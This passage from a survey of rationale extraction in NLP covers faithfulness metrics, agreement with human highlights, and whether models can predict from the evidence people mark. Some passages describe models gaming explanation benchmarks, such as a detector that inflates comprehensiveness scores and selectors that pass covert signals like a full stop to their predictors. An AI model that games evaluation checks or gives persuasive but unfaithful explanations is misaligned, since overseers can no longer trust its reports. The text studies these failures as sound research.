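Some papers also reverse the scale of sufficiency, so that higher is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the full-text probability from the rationale-only one, which turns the 0.10 in the example into −0.10. Carton, Rathore and Tan set any negative drop in probability to zero and then subtract the drop from 1, which would give 0.90.

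For models with soft scores, someone has to decide how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring tokens as the average human highlight contains, or average over several deletion levels. In the second case, $r_1$ to $r_5$ are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and the comprehensiveness score is

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r_k)_j\big]$$

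where $|B|=5$ is the number of levels. This average is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. At $k=0$ nothing has gone yet and the drop is zero, so the formula divides the sum of five drops by six. If the drops are 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, they add up to 1.00 and the score is 0.17. The sufficiency version keeps the top tokens instead of deleting them.

Papers use different levels. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, leave out the 1% level and take a plain average of the other four, which would give 0.245 for the same drops. Rounding also matters, because an average e-SNLI text has 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% of it are both less than one token.

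DeYoung and colleagues report these scores only for soft scoring. They consider hard selection faithful by construction and report only its overlap with human highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such exemptions because they hold that a claim of built-in interpretability needs testing like any other. However, the test does not fit select-then-predict models well. Their predictor normally never receives the full text, so computing $m(x)_j$ would require an input that the model does not use.

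### Why these scores can mislead

These scores allow a fair comparison only between rationales of similar length, because longer ones have an advantage. A selector that keeps the whole text has a sufficiency of 0, and deleting the whole text usually causes a large drop in confidence. When evidence is repeated, deleting one copy may hardly lower the model's confidence, even if the model used both. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is often false.

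A model's default answer can also distort the scores. WikiAttack is a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks, so harmless comments usually have no highlighted text. The model that Carton, Rathore and Tan tested predicts "no attack" even when given no text. For one harmless comment, the rationale scored a nearly perfect 0.971 on their reversed sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness.

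They correct for this with the null difference $N$, the drop in confidence when the model receives no text at all. With $C$ for comprehensiveness and $D$ for the drop when only the rationale is kept, the corrected scores are

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{normalised sufficiency}=1-\frac{D}{N}$$

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example, $C$ is 0.35 and $D$ is 0.10. If the model gives the predicted class 0.50 without any text, $N$ is 0.40 and the corrected scores are 0.88 and 0.75. But if it gives that class 0.80 without any text, $N$ is only 0.10 and normalised sufficiency is 0. In that case the rationale alone leaves the model no more confident than an empty page would, although the uncorrected sufficiency is 0.10 in both cases.

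Text with words deleted is also unlike the data that models normally train on, so a drop in confidence might reflect either the missing evidence or the unusual text. Hase, Xie and Bansal accept that, for a given trained model, the deletion did cause the drop. They worry that the model has learned nothing about such texts, so its output depends partly on its initial weights and the random seed, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They give the hypothetical example of a BERT model trained to classify single words. Replacing any word with BERT's mask token produces the same input, and every score would depend on the model's output for that input, even though it never occurred in training.

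Their remedy is to pair each training example with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, the models handled incomplete text much better, and the faithfulness scores changed drastically. However, this method requires retraining, so it cannot be used to assess an existing model unchanged.

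Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited the oddness of the edited texts. They added a detector to a classifier that identifies whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. The classifier works as before on full texts, but the system outputs complete confidence in the predicted class for a rationale alone and none for a text without its rationale. On Movie Reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or rationales on the original reviews. The score for randomly chosen tokens rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of the best method without the detector. Ordinary classifiers have no such detector, but the experiment shows that a worthless rationale can get a good score. A model trained with a method such as UNIREX, which uses these scores as training objectives, could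 therefore learn to treat edited texts differently instead of relying on better rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider deletion tests unsuitable for large language models that explain their own answers. Such a model may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, or refuse to answer because the text no longer makes sense. They acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation that named the deleted words.

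No explanation captures everything a model does, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree. A method may be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

### Should rationales agree with people?

Researchers disagree about whether high overlap with human highlights is worth aiming for, partly because they use the same highlights for two purposes. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) separates explanations, which give the reasons behind a model's prediction, from evidence, which lets a user quickly check whether the prediction is correct. The paper's example is the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." Horror films tend to get lower ratings, so a model may rely on "horror" to predict a negative review, and an explanation of the model should include that word. But no expert would mark "horror"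 as evidence that the review is negative, whereas "lacks cohesion" is a criticism of the film.

According to Pruthi and colleagues, researchers can compare evidence with human highlights because it depends on the task, but they cannot do this for explanations, which depend on the model. Their system classifies the whole text first and then looks for evidence that fits the predicted label. It can also extract evidence for the other label, which helps a user weigh a mixed review. They argue that labels alone cannot teach a system to find evidence, because a word like "horror" can help predict the label without being evidence for it.

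Dai and Goebel reject overlap with human highlights as an objective measure of rationales. They think the selector should discover which features predict the label in the training data, whether or not people would agree. In the radiology example, the hospital's name is a good rationale because it is faithful to the model and warns the reader not to trust the diagnosis. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that human expectations are independent of the model and so reveal nothing about how it works. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem. They argue that a user wants to understand the decision, while a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade the user that the decision was right. If the decision is wrong, the explanation makes the error closer to a lie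 than to an innocent mistake.

Dai and Goebel propose measuring accuracy at a fixed rationale length instead. This requires no annotators and lets models find patterns that people have missed. A serious weakness is that a selector could pass on a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictor could then be perfectly accurate using a single token from which the reader learns nothing. Dai and Goebel recognise that the two modules can develop covert signals of this kind, and consider studies with human users a valuable step before real-world use.

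Fok and Weld argue that when someone has to make a single decision with a model's advice, being able to verify the advice matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. A person may reach an answer by intuition and only afterwards work out an argument for it. The argument is still useful if others can check it, even though it does not describe how the person found the answer.

To support this, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental comparisons of people deciding with AI advice, looking for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five comparisons where the explanation let people check the answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence score, without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were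 checkable, and the five successes came from different kinds of tasks, including trivia questions and mazes.

Their argument supports human-like highlights for some tasks more than others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to answer where Albert Einstein was born. But in the review that opens with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise makes the wrong answer look right, and the reader would have to read the whole review to discover the mistake. By this standard, matching human highlights is a more sensible goal for FEVER, where one sentence can often settle a claim, than for Movie Reviews.

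Other defences of plausibility concern how people receive explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as a precondition for understanding an explanation, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it partly because it makes people more willing to accept explanations. But acceptance does not help when the model is wrong, and an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

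Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be both useful and faithful, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. This seems too strict for a single fact-checking decision, since a sentence that proves the claim is good evidence however the model found it. But faithfulness is essential for someone deciding whether to trust the model on future cases. For example, a selector that has learned to highlight symptoms, as doctors do, could leave out the hospital's name even when that name determined the diagnosis. Leaving it out would increase the selector's overlap with the doctors' highlights.

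## How closely unsupervised selectors match human highlights

A selector trained on labels alone, which papers call unsupervised, learns to keep the words people highlight only if they also help the predictor. Researchers have measured token F1 scores from 0 to 0.90 for such selectors. Much of that range comes from differences between datasets and failed training, so each score needs a reference point.

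Two references follow from the share $h$ of the text that annotators highlighted. A selector that keeps the whole text has a recall of 1 and a precision of $h$. A selector that keeps a random share $s$ of the tokens has, on average, a recall of $s$ and a precision of $h$. Their token F1 scores are therefore about

$$F_{\text{whole}}=\frac{2h}{1+h},\qquad F_{\text{random}}=\frac{2hs}{h+s}$$

In MultiRC, where annotators highlighted 17.4% of the text, keeping everything scores about 0.30 and keeping a random 17.4% scores about 0.17.

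### Why early selectors scored zero

DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model twice on each ERASER dataset, once with human highlights and once without.

| Dataset | Token F1, labels alone | Token F1, labels and highlights | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.35 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 0.456 | 0.30 |
| CoS-E | 0 | 0.331 | 0.42 |
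| FEVER | 0 | 0.234 | 0.33 |

The scores in the last column come from the formula above, except for Movie Reviews, where Paranjape and colleagues measured the score directly. Both versions of the model also scored zero on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, so the lack of highlights cannot be the only cause there.

A selector that kept everything would have scored well above zero, so these selectors probably kept little or nothing. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to failed training and give no cause for the other three. They trained the model with REINFORCE, in which the selector draws a random mask and the predictor classifies the masked text. The algorithm then makes that mask more likely if the loss was low and less likely if it was high. Every kept token adds to the size penalty, which makes the penalty a much clearer signal than the single loss value. A selector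 can therefore learn to keep nothing before it learns which tokens are useful.

On Movie Reviews, the unsupervised selector had a higher token F1 than the supervised one, but its span F1 was only 0.012, compared with 0.124. Training on highlights made the selected phrases more like the annotators'.

Carton and colleagues got rid of the zeros on MultiRC and FEVER by changing the training in two ways. They replaced REINFORCE with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each token's scores for being kept or dropped and converts them into a number between 0 and 1. The loss has a gradient with respect to that number, so each token gets its own feedback. They also trained the predictor on full texts first, so it could already classify when the selector began to learn. They suggest that this pretraining reduces collapse, but both changes could have contributed.

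| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Random, same length | Whole text | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.185 | 0.279 | 0.222 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.465 |
| FEVER | 0.205 | 0.251 | 0.226 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.684 |
| e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.726 | 0.406 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.587 |

The random and whole-text columns are estimates based on the average text and highlight lengths that Carton and colleagues report. By these estimates, the selector beat a random choice on all three datasets but never beat keeping the whole text. On e-SNLI it kept about two thirds of the words, which explains its high recall. Better training had fixed the collapse, but the rationales still did not look much like human ones.

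### A penalty with a target length

Paranjape and colleagues took a different approach to controlling length. They started from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input so that it retains as little information as possible about the original while still predicting the label. Their selector gives each sentence $j$ a probability $p_j$ of being kept, and they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y\mid z\odot x)\big]+\beta\sum_j\left[p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\pi}+(1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}\right]$$

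The first term is the usual prediction loss, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label $y$ given the kept sentences $z\odot x$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selector's probabilities and a target $\pi$, the share of sentences the developer wants to keep. With a target of 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is 0 if its probability is 0.2, about 0.15 if it is 0.02 and about 1.15 if it is 0.9. Giving a sentence a high probability therefore adds a large penalty, which lowers the total loss only if the sentence improves the prediction enough to offset it. A probability near 0 adds a small penalty, which discourages the selector from dropping everything.

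A simpler penalty that applies only above the target does not stop the selector from keeping too few sentences. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, a selector trained with this penalty kept 11% of sentences, while the bottleneck selector kept 26%. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, they kept 4% and 22%. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues keep the highest-scoring sentences up to the target share, so all their selectors produce rationales of equal length.

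| Dataset | Simpler penalty | Bottleneck | Random, same length | Whole text | Supervised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.20 | 0.337 | 0.781 |
| MultiRC | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.20 | 0.291 | 0.412 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.351 | 0.162 |
| BoolQ | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.184 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.548 |
| Beer reviews | 0.493 | 0.531 | – | 0.384 | – |

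The figures are token F1, and the random column is again a rough estimate. The bottleneck selector beat the simpler penalty on every dataset, but it clearly outperformed selecting the whole text only on FEVER and the beer reviews. On Movie Reviews, it did about as well as choosing sentences at random. The Evidence Inference scores are low partly because Paranjape and colleagues first cut each long article down to one passage. Only 51.8% of those passages contained any highlighted text, so no selector could have found the evidence in the rest.

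### Starting from an ordinary classifier

Jain and colleagues avoid training the selector and predictor together. Their method, FRESH, mentioned earlier, trains a new predictor only on the text that scored highest in an ordinary classifier. A token's score is either its attention weight or its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the token's vector changed slightly. The kept text can be the top-scoring tokens or the unbroken span with the highest total score.

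The length of the selected text was set to the average share that annotators highlighted, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, so human highlights still influence the result. On Movie Reviews, the final classifier used 30% of the text and predicted the labels with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read everything. On MultiRC, it used 20% of the text and reached 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the classifier that read everything.

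Jain and colleagues asked people to predict labels from the rationales instead of measuring overlap. They took 100 test examples from each of the two datasets and showed each rationale to three crowdworkers, who guessed the label and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the text was to read. The accuracy figures use the workers' majority guess.

| Rationale | Movie Reviews: accuracy | Movie Reviews: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
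|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlight | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate tokens | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random, one span | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, separate tokens | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

On Movie Reviews, FRESH selected useful text, although a random span was enough to identify most labels. On MultiRC, its spans led to only four more correct answers out of 100 than random spans, a difference that could easily be chance. Human highlights led to 18 more than FRESH's spans, so the passages contained evidence that FRESH missed. The classifier that supplied the scores had an F1 of only 0.68 even when given the whole passage, and it may never have learned to use that evidence.

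Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, don't train a second classifier at all. They take an ordinary BERT classifier and search for the best mask for each review separately. The mask gives each word a number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, which blends the word's vector $x_i$ with the vector $b_i$ of an uninformative padding token:

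$$\tilde x_i=\lambda_i x_i+(1-\lambda_i)b_i$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to make the predicted class likely from the kept text and unlikely from the rest. One penalty favours short rationales, and another makes neighbouring words take similar mask values so that the mask picks out phrases. The search takes two to three minutes per review.

On Movie Reviews, the only text dataset in the study, the method had a token F1 of 0.473, while the other explanation methods scored between 0.425 and 0.436. Brinner and Zarrieß report that annotators highlighted 31.4% of the words in the test reviews, so selecting every word of an average review would score about 0.48, which makes token F1 weak evidence here. (Paranjape and colleagues report a lower score for selecting the whole text, perhaps because they processed the reviews differently.) The method's advantage is clearer in span F1, where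 it scored 0.163 and the other methods scored at most 0.125. Without the penalty that favours phrases, its span F1 fell to 0.091.

### Beer and hotel reviews

Agreement is often higher on the beer and hotel reviews, where each model predicts the rating of one aspect, such as a beer's appearance. The beer highlights are the sentence tags that Lei and colleagues used to check their selector. According to *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), both datasets have highlights only in the test set, so papers compare unsupervised selectors with each other rather than with a supervised one.

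These highlights mark sentences by topic, whether or not they justify the rating. A selector can therefore match them by finding the right topic, which is often easy. For example, a beer review printed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the appearance with "a", the smell with "s" and the taste with "t". MultiRC is harder because the selector has to find several sentences that together answer a particular question.

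Liu and colleagues compare a basic selector with a stronger one at three target lengths. The selectors in this table use GRUs, which are recurrent networks much smaller than BERT. Each cell gives the basic selector's token F1, then the stronger one's.

| Aspect of the beer | About 10% kept | About 20% kept | About 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.488 / 0.577 | 0.721 / 0.827 | 0.657 / 0.746 |
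| Aroma | 0.637 / 0.669 | 0.498 / 0.712 | 0.520 / 0.551 |
| Palate | 0.587 / 0.626 | 0.588 / 0.537 | 0.415 / 0.442 |

Annotators highlighted 18.5% of the text for appearance, according to *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), so selecting a random 20% of it would score only about 0.19. Hotel reviews are harder. With about 10% of the text kept, the stronger selector scored 0.394 to 0.573 on three hotel aspects, and the basic one scored 0.316 to 0.471.

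The beer scores reveal little about how selectors handle negative reviews, because 923 of the 936 reviews with appearance highlights are positive. Liu and colleagues also used a single random seed for all their text experiments, arguing that a gain across many settings is unlikely to be luck. But the choice of seed can greatly affect scores. When Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, trained the selector of Bastings and colleagues on beer reviews with five seeds, its token F1 ranged from 0.00 to 0.90.

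Guerreiro and Martins replace random sampling with an optimisation step that picks the highest-scoring tokens within a fixed budget and gives a bonus for adjacent ones. Across five seeds, their selector's agreement with human highlights ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 on beer reviews. On hotel reviews it averaged 0.37, compared with 0.52 for Bastings and colleagues' selector, so greater stability across seeds did not always bring closer agreement.

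Larger pretrained networks have not solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues compared selectors on appearance, keeping about 10% of the text, the basic selector scored 0.200 with BERT and 0.488 with a GRU. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes severe collapse in selectors built on pretrained models and reports that its remedy improved F1 by up to 31% on appearance. But BERT selectors do not always collapse. Paranjape and colleagues' BERT selector, which chose whole sentences, scored 0.531 on beer reviews.

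### Why selectors and annotators disagree

Selectors and annotators disagree in some cases because a text contains more evidence than the predictor needs. One film review in Brinner and Zarrieß's paper praises the lead actors' "marvelous chemistry" and later calls them "completely convincing". Either phrase could be enough to predict a positive label, and the size penalty favors selecting only one. An annotator who has to mark all the evidence would highlight both, along with several other compliments. Measured against those highlights, a selector that chose one phrase would have perfect precision but low recall.

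In other cases, the selected words predict the label without justifying it, like "horror" in the earlier example of a film review. Paranjape and colleagues found a more complex case in a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City*. Their model predicted "positive" from sentences that praised the first *Babe* film or mentioned the sequel's good reviews elsewhere. Praise usually indicates a positive review, but this praise was not the reviewer's opinion of the film under review.

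A fixed selection length limits the score even if the selector ranks every token correctly. If it keeps a share $s$ of the text and annotators highlighted a share $h$, the highest possible token F1 is

$$F_{\max}=\frac{2\min(s,h)}{s+h}$$

For beer appearance, Liu and colleagues' stronger selector kept 11.3%, 19.8% and 28.8% of the text at the three target lengths. Because annotators highlighted 18.5% of the text on average, the highest possible scores at these lengths are about 0.76, 0.97 and 0.78. At the longest setting, the selector found 95% of the highlighted tokens and scored 0.746, close to the maximum. Its score was lower than the 0.827 it reached at the middle setting because it had to keep extra text, not because it missed more evidence.

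Selectors and annotators may also mark text in units of different lengths. Suppose an annotator marks all five tokens of "she has five friends." and the selector keeps only "five". Precision is 1, recall is 0.2 and token F1 is 0.33, although the selector found the answer to the question. Guerreiro and Martins expected methods that pick scattered tokens to do badly on beer and hotel reviews because annotators there marked whole sentences. The reverse happens on Movie Reviews, where annotators marked phrases, so a selector that can choose only whole sentences has to include words that nobody marked.

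Finally, a selector can collapse in ways other than keeping everything or nothing. In a positive beer review that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration, the selector kept only a single full stop, a real example of the covert signal imagined earlier. Such a signal can start by accident. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to rely on them, and training then pushes the selector to pick more.

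To test how easily a predictor learns from such tokens, they trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, ignoring the label. A predictor trained on these essentially random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had memorised accidental patterns.

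Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which is trained to find tokens in negative reviews that make the predictor output "positive", and tokens in positive reviews that make it output "negative". Training the predictor to give both labels equal probability on those tokens removes the selector's reward for choosing them. The stronger selector in the beer table uses this method and also shares an encoder with the predictor.

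### What a low score says about the model

A model can agree poorly with human highlights and still predict nearly as well as one that reads the full text. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues' unsupervised model had a token F1 of only 0.222, but its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1% for a BERT classifier that read the full text. DeYoung and colleagues found no strong link between agreement and predictive performance across their models, while Paranjape and colleagues found a positive one among theirs. The two studies compared different kinds of models, and neither result is enough to infer a model's predictive performance from its agreement, or the reverse.

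Low agreement also doesn't make a rationale unfaithful, since a select-then-predict model is faithful by construction however strange the selected words look. Among methods that explain an existing classifier, Brinner and Zarrieß found that Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its span F1 was less than half that of their own method. They point out that Shapley value sampling has an advantage on comprehensiveness and sufficiency because it works in much the same way as those measures. They also accept that if a network does not reason as people do, an accurate explanation of it won't resemble a human one.

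Low overlap with human highlights is a sign that readers may not find their own reasons in the rationale, and it gives a developer cause to look for a fault that accuracy alone may not reveal. Unlike Dai and Goebel, Liu and colleagues rely mainly on this overlap, because a selector that picks meaningless tokens can still lead to accurate predictions. Testing on new reviews exposed the predictor trained on random selections, but it might not expose a selector that uses a full stop as a signal, because the selector also reads the new reviews and can keep sending the same signal.

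Giving the selected text to a separate classifier trained on full texts could help distinguish these cases. If that classifier still predicts the right label, the selector has probably found either real evidence that annotators marked elsewhere or words that merely correlate with the label. If its accuracy is close to chance, as it was on the random beer selections, the selected words probably carry little evidence. The result would need the same caution as the deletion scores, because the classifier was not trained on such incomplete text.

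## Whether a model can predict from the evidence people mark

A selector that matched human highlights perfectly would pass only the highlighted text to its predictor. Training the selector on highlights therefore assumes that this text is enough to predict the label.

The assumption can fail because a highlight leaves out something a reader needs, or because a highlight that is enough for a person is not enough for the model. Carton, Rathore and Tan give an example of each. In the first, from FEVER, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's highlight omits the album's title, and when the model received only the highlight, its confidence in its original answer fell by 0.995. In the second, from e-SNLI, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator highlighted those two words, which let a person see the contradiction,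 but the model's confidence fell by 0.998.

### How human highlights score

To find out how common such failures are, Carton, Rathore and Tan measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human highlights on six datasets. Four are in ERASER (Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), and the others are WikiAttack and SST, a set of film-review snippets. SST has sentiment ratings for every phrase instead of highlights, so they treated a phrase as evidence if its rating was stronger than that of any phrase inside it. They trained four classifiers on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and RoBERTa (a pretrained network similar to BERT).

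RoBERTa was generally the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets human highlights had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Some of this is an artefact, because a model's confidence can't drop far if it is never very high. Correcting for a model's default answer, using the null difference, removed the weaker models' general advantage. In FEVER, deleting the highlight had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but after the correction the two were about even.

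Even the corrected scores are unstable. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency of the FEVER highlights kept fluctuating. A modest drop in confidence also does not necessarily change the model's answer. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.15 on average when it was given only the highlights, yet its accuracy rose. On SST, confidence fell by almost the same amount and accuracy fell too.

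### Accuracy from highlights alone

Carton and colleagues therefore measure accuracy directly. They define sufficiency-accuracy as the share of examples that a model labels correctly when it receives only the rationale. For human highlights, this is

$$\mathrm{SA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i\odot h_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $x_i\odot h_i$ is the highlighted part of text $i$, $f$ gives the model's predicted label, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency penalises a highlight that changes the model's mind, even if the model was wrong before. Sufficiency-accuracy counts that change as a success.

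The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier that had trained only on full texts.

| Dataset | Full text | Highlights only |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

These figures probably underestimate how much information the highlights contain, because the classifier was not trained on texts with most of their words missing. When Carton and colleagues replaced the unmarked words with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, accuracy was lower on all three datasets, even though the model had the same words to read.

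They then trained a second classifier on both full and highlighted texts. The method of hiding words made little difference to this classifier, and it was more accurate on highlights than on full texts on all three datasets, by a lot on MultiRC and e-SNLI and slightly on FEVER. This result probably overestimates how useful the highlights are, because a model that trains on them can learn to infer the label from which words annotators marked. On e-SNLI, where the rules for marking differed by label, accuracy came close to 100%.

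Carton and colleagues suggest that the true value lies between the two estimates. For MultiRC, both estimates are higher than the accuracy from full text, so the highlights help this model. For FEVER, both are close to the full-text accuracy. For e-SNLI, the range of 74% to nearly 100% is too wide to be informative.

Carton, Rathore and Tan earlier ran a similar comparison with RoBERTa on their six datasets, but they trained their adapted model on highlights alone. They judged the highlights a good basis for accurate predictions on FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews, a mixed one on e-SNLI and a poor one on SST and WikiAttack. The WikiAttack result is the least certain because only 1,049 comments in that dataset have highlights.

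### When the selection is imperfect

No selector reproduces human highlights exactly, so Carton and colleagues also corrupted the MultiRC highlights and gave them to the classifier trained on full texts. They randomly dropped highlighted tokens, added unmarked ones, or swapped highlighted tokens for unmarked ones.

Highlights were no longer better than the full text once about 40% of their tokens were removed. Adding the same number of unmarked tokens did much less harm. By this test, a selector needs a recall of about 60% to be useful on MultiRC, and the ordinary supervised selector in the same study had a recall of 52.9%. The comparison is rough because a trained selector doesn't omit tokens at random. It may miss a whole sentence and keep the others intact.

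Complete highlights also sometimes misled the classifier. It answered 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong from the highlights, but most of those were hard anyway, since it got only 27% of them right from the full text. Highlights therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all examples and a wrong answer into a right one in about 13%, which gives the net gain of 6 points.

Accuracy is more sensitive to missing highlighted tokens on FEVER and e-SNLI than on MultiRC. Carton and colleagues looked only at examples that the classifier got right from the complete highlight. On MultiRC, accuracy on these examples fell below the full-text level after they dropped about half of the highlighted tokens. On FEVER, it fell below that level after they dropped about 10%, and on e-SNLI after only 3% or 4%. The fall comes early on FEVER partly because full-text accuracy is already about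 90%.

Whether part of a highlight is still useful depends on how its words work together. Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this by randomly removing more and more of each highlight and recalculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "delightful", and the annotator marked both words. If "delightful" is removed from the highlight, "superb" is still enough for a prediction, so sufficiency barely worsens. But the text outside the highlight now includes "delightful", which makes that text enough for a prediction too, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. They found this pattern of redundancy in Movie Reviews, SST and WikiAttack.

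In MultiRC and e-SNLI, by contrast, sufficiency worsened quickly and comprehensiveness fell slowly. This happens when the marked words are informative only in combination. For example, "She has five friends" does not answer how many people Susan called unless the predictor is also given the statement that she called all of her friends. A selector that finds half of the evidence may do well on a film review but fail on a question like this one.

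### Stronger predictors

BERT gets about a third of MultiRC wrong even with the whole passage, so highlights may help it mainly by showing it where the evidence is. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, ran the test on two much larger models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 300 texts from each of five datasets. They gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training them on the tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

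| Dataset | Full text | Highlights only | Highlights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893 | 0.827 | 0.663 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.633 |
| WikiAttack | 0.777 | 0.917 | 0.533 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.721 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.733 | 0.850 | 0.677 |

On MultiRC, GPT-4 did worse with only the highlights than with the whole passage, the reverse of BERT's result. When Elbakian and Carton gave it the passage and the highlights together, its accuracy was 0.887, almost the same as with the passage alone. GPT-4 apparently had little trouble finding the evidence, so the highlights added nothing new, and without the surrounding sentences it lost context it had been using. Gemini's accuracy moved in the same direction as GPT-4's on all five datasets.

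Some of the gains on the other datasets are less convincing than others. In WikiAttack, an empty highlight suggests that the comment is harmless. An empty highlight may also hint at the label in SciFact, because an abstract with no information about the claim contains nothing to mark.

The last column shows that the models do depend on the highlighted text. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, likewise found that masking human highlights made open-weight language models less confident in correct answers. The highlighted text is therefore important to the prediction, but it may not be enough to make one.

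The gain on Evidence Inference is the easiest to interpret, because doctors marked a passage regardless of whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference. Smaller models also predict better from the marked passages. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, a recurrent network had an F1 of 0.51 from full articles and 0.76 from the marked passages. A newer classifier, built on a version of RoBERTa trained on scientific text, reached 0.85 from those passages, compared with 0.78 when a trained selector found the evidence first.

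### Does sufficiency predict what a model can learn?

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, expected that a sufficiency score alone could show which highlights are worth training on, which would save developers the work of running these tests. They used six datasets: SST, HateXplain, e-SNLI, a set of sentences labelled as arguments or not (AURC-8), and two that they built from existing grammar and name annotations. In the name dataset, the task is to say whether a sentence mentions a person, and the highlight is the person's name. Counting variants, they had 14 tasks. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on each task, using three random seeds. All four models had between 110 and 160 million parameters.

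They calculate sufficiency for the correct label and call it contextual impact, because a high score means that the unmarked words add a lot to the model's confidence in that label. The score depended heavily on the model. It was positive on most tasks for BERT but negative overall for ModernBERT, which was typically more confident when given only the highlights.

They compared this score with two measures of how much a model learns from highlights:

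$$TC=\frac{F_1(\text{trained token classifier})}{F_1(\text{majority label for every token})},\qquad AR=\frac{F_1(\text{with attention supervision})}{F_1(\text{without it})}$$

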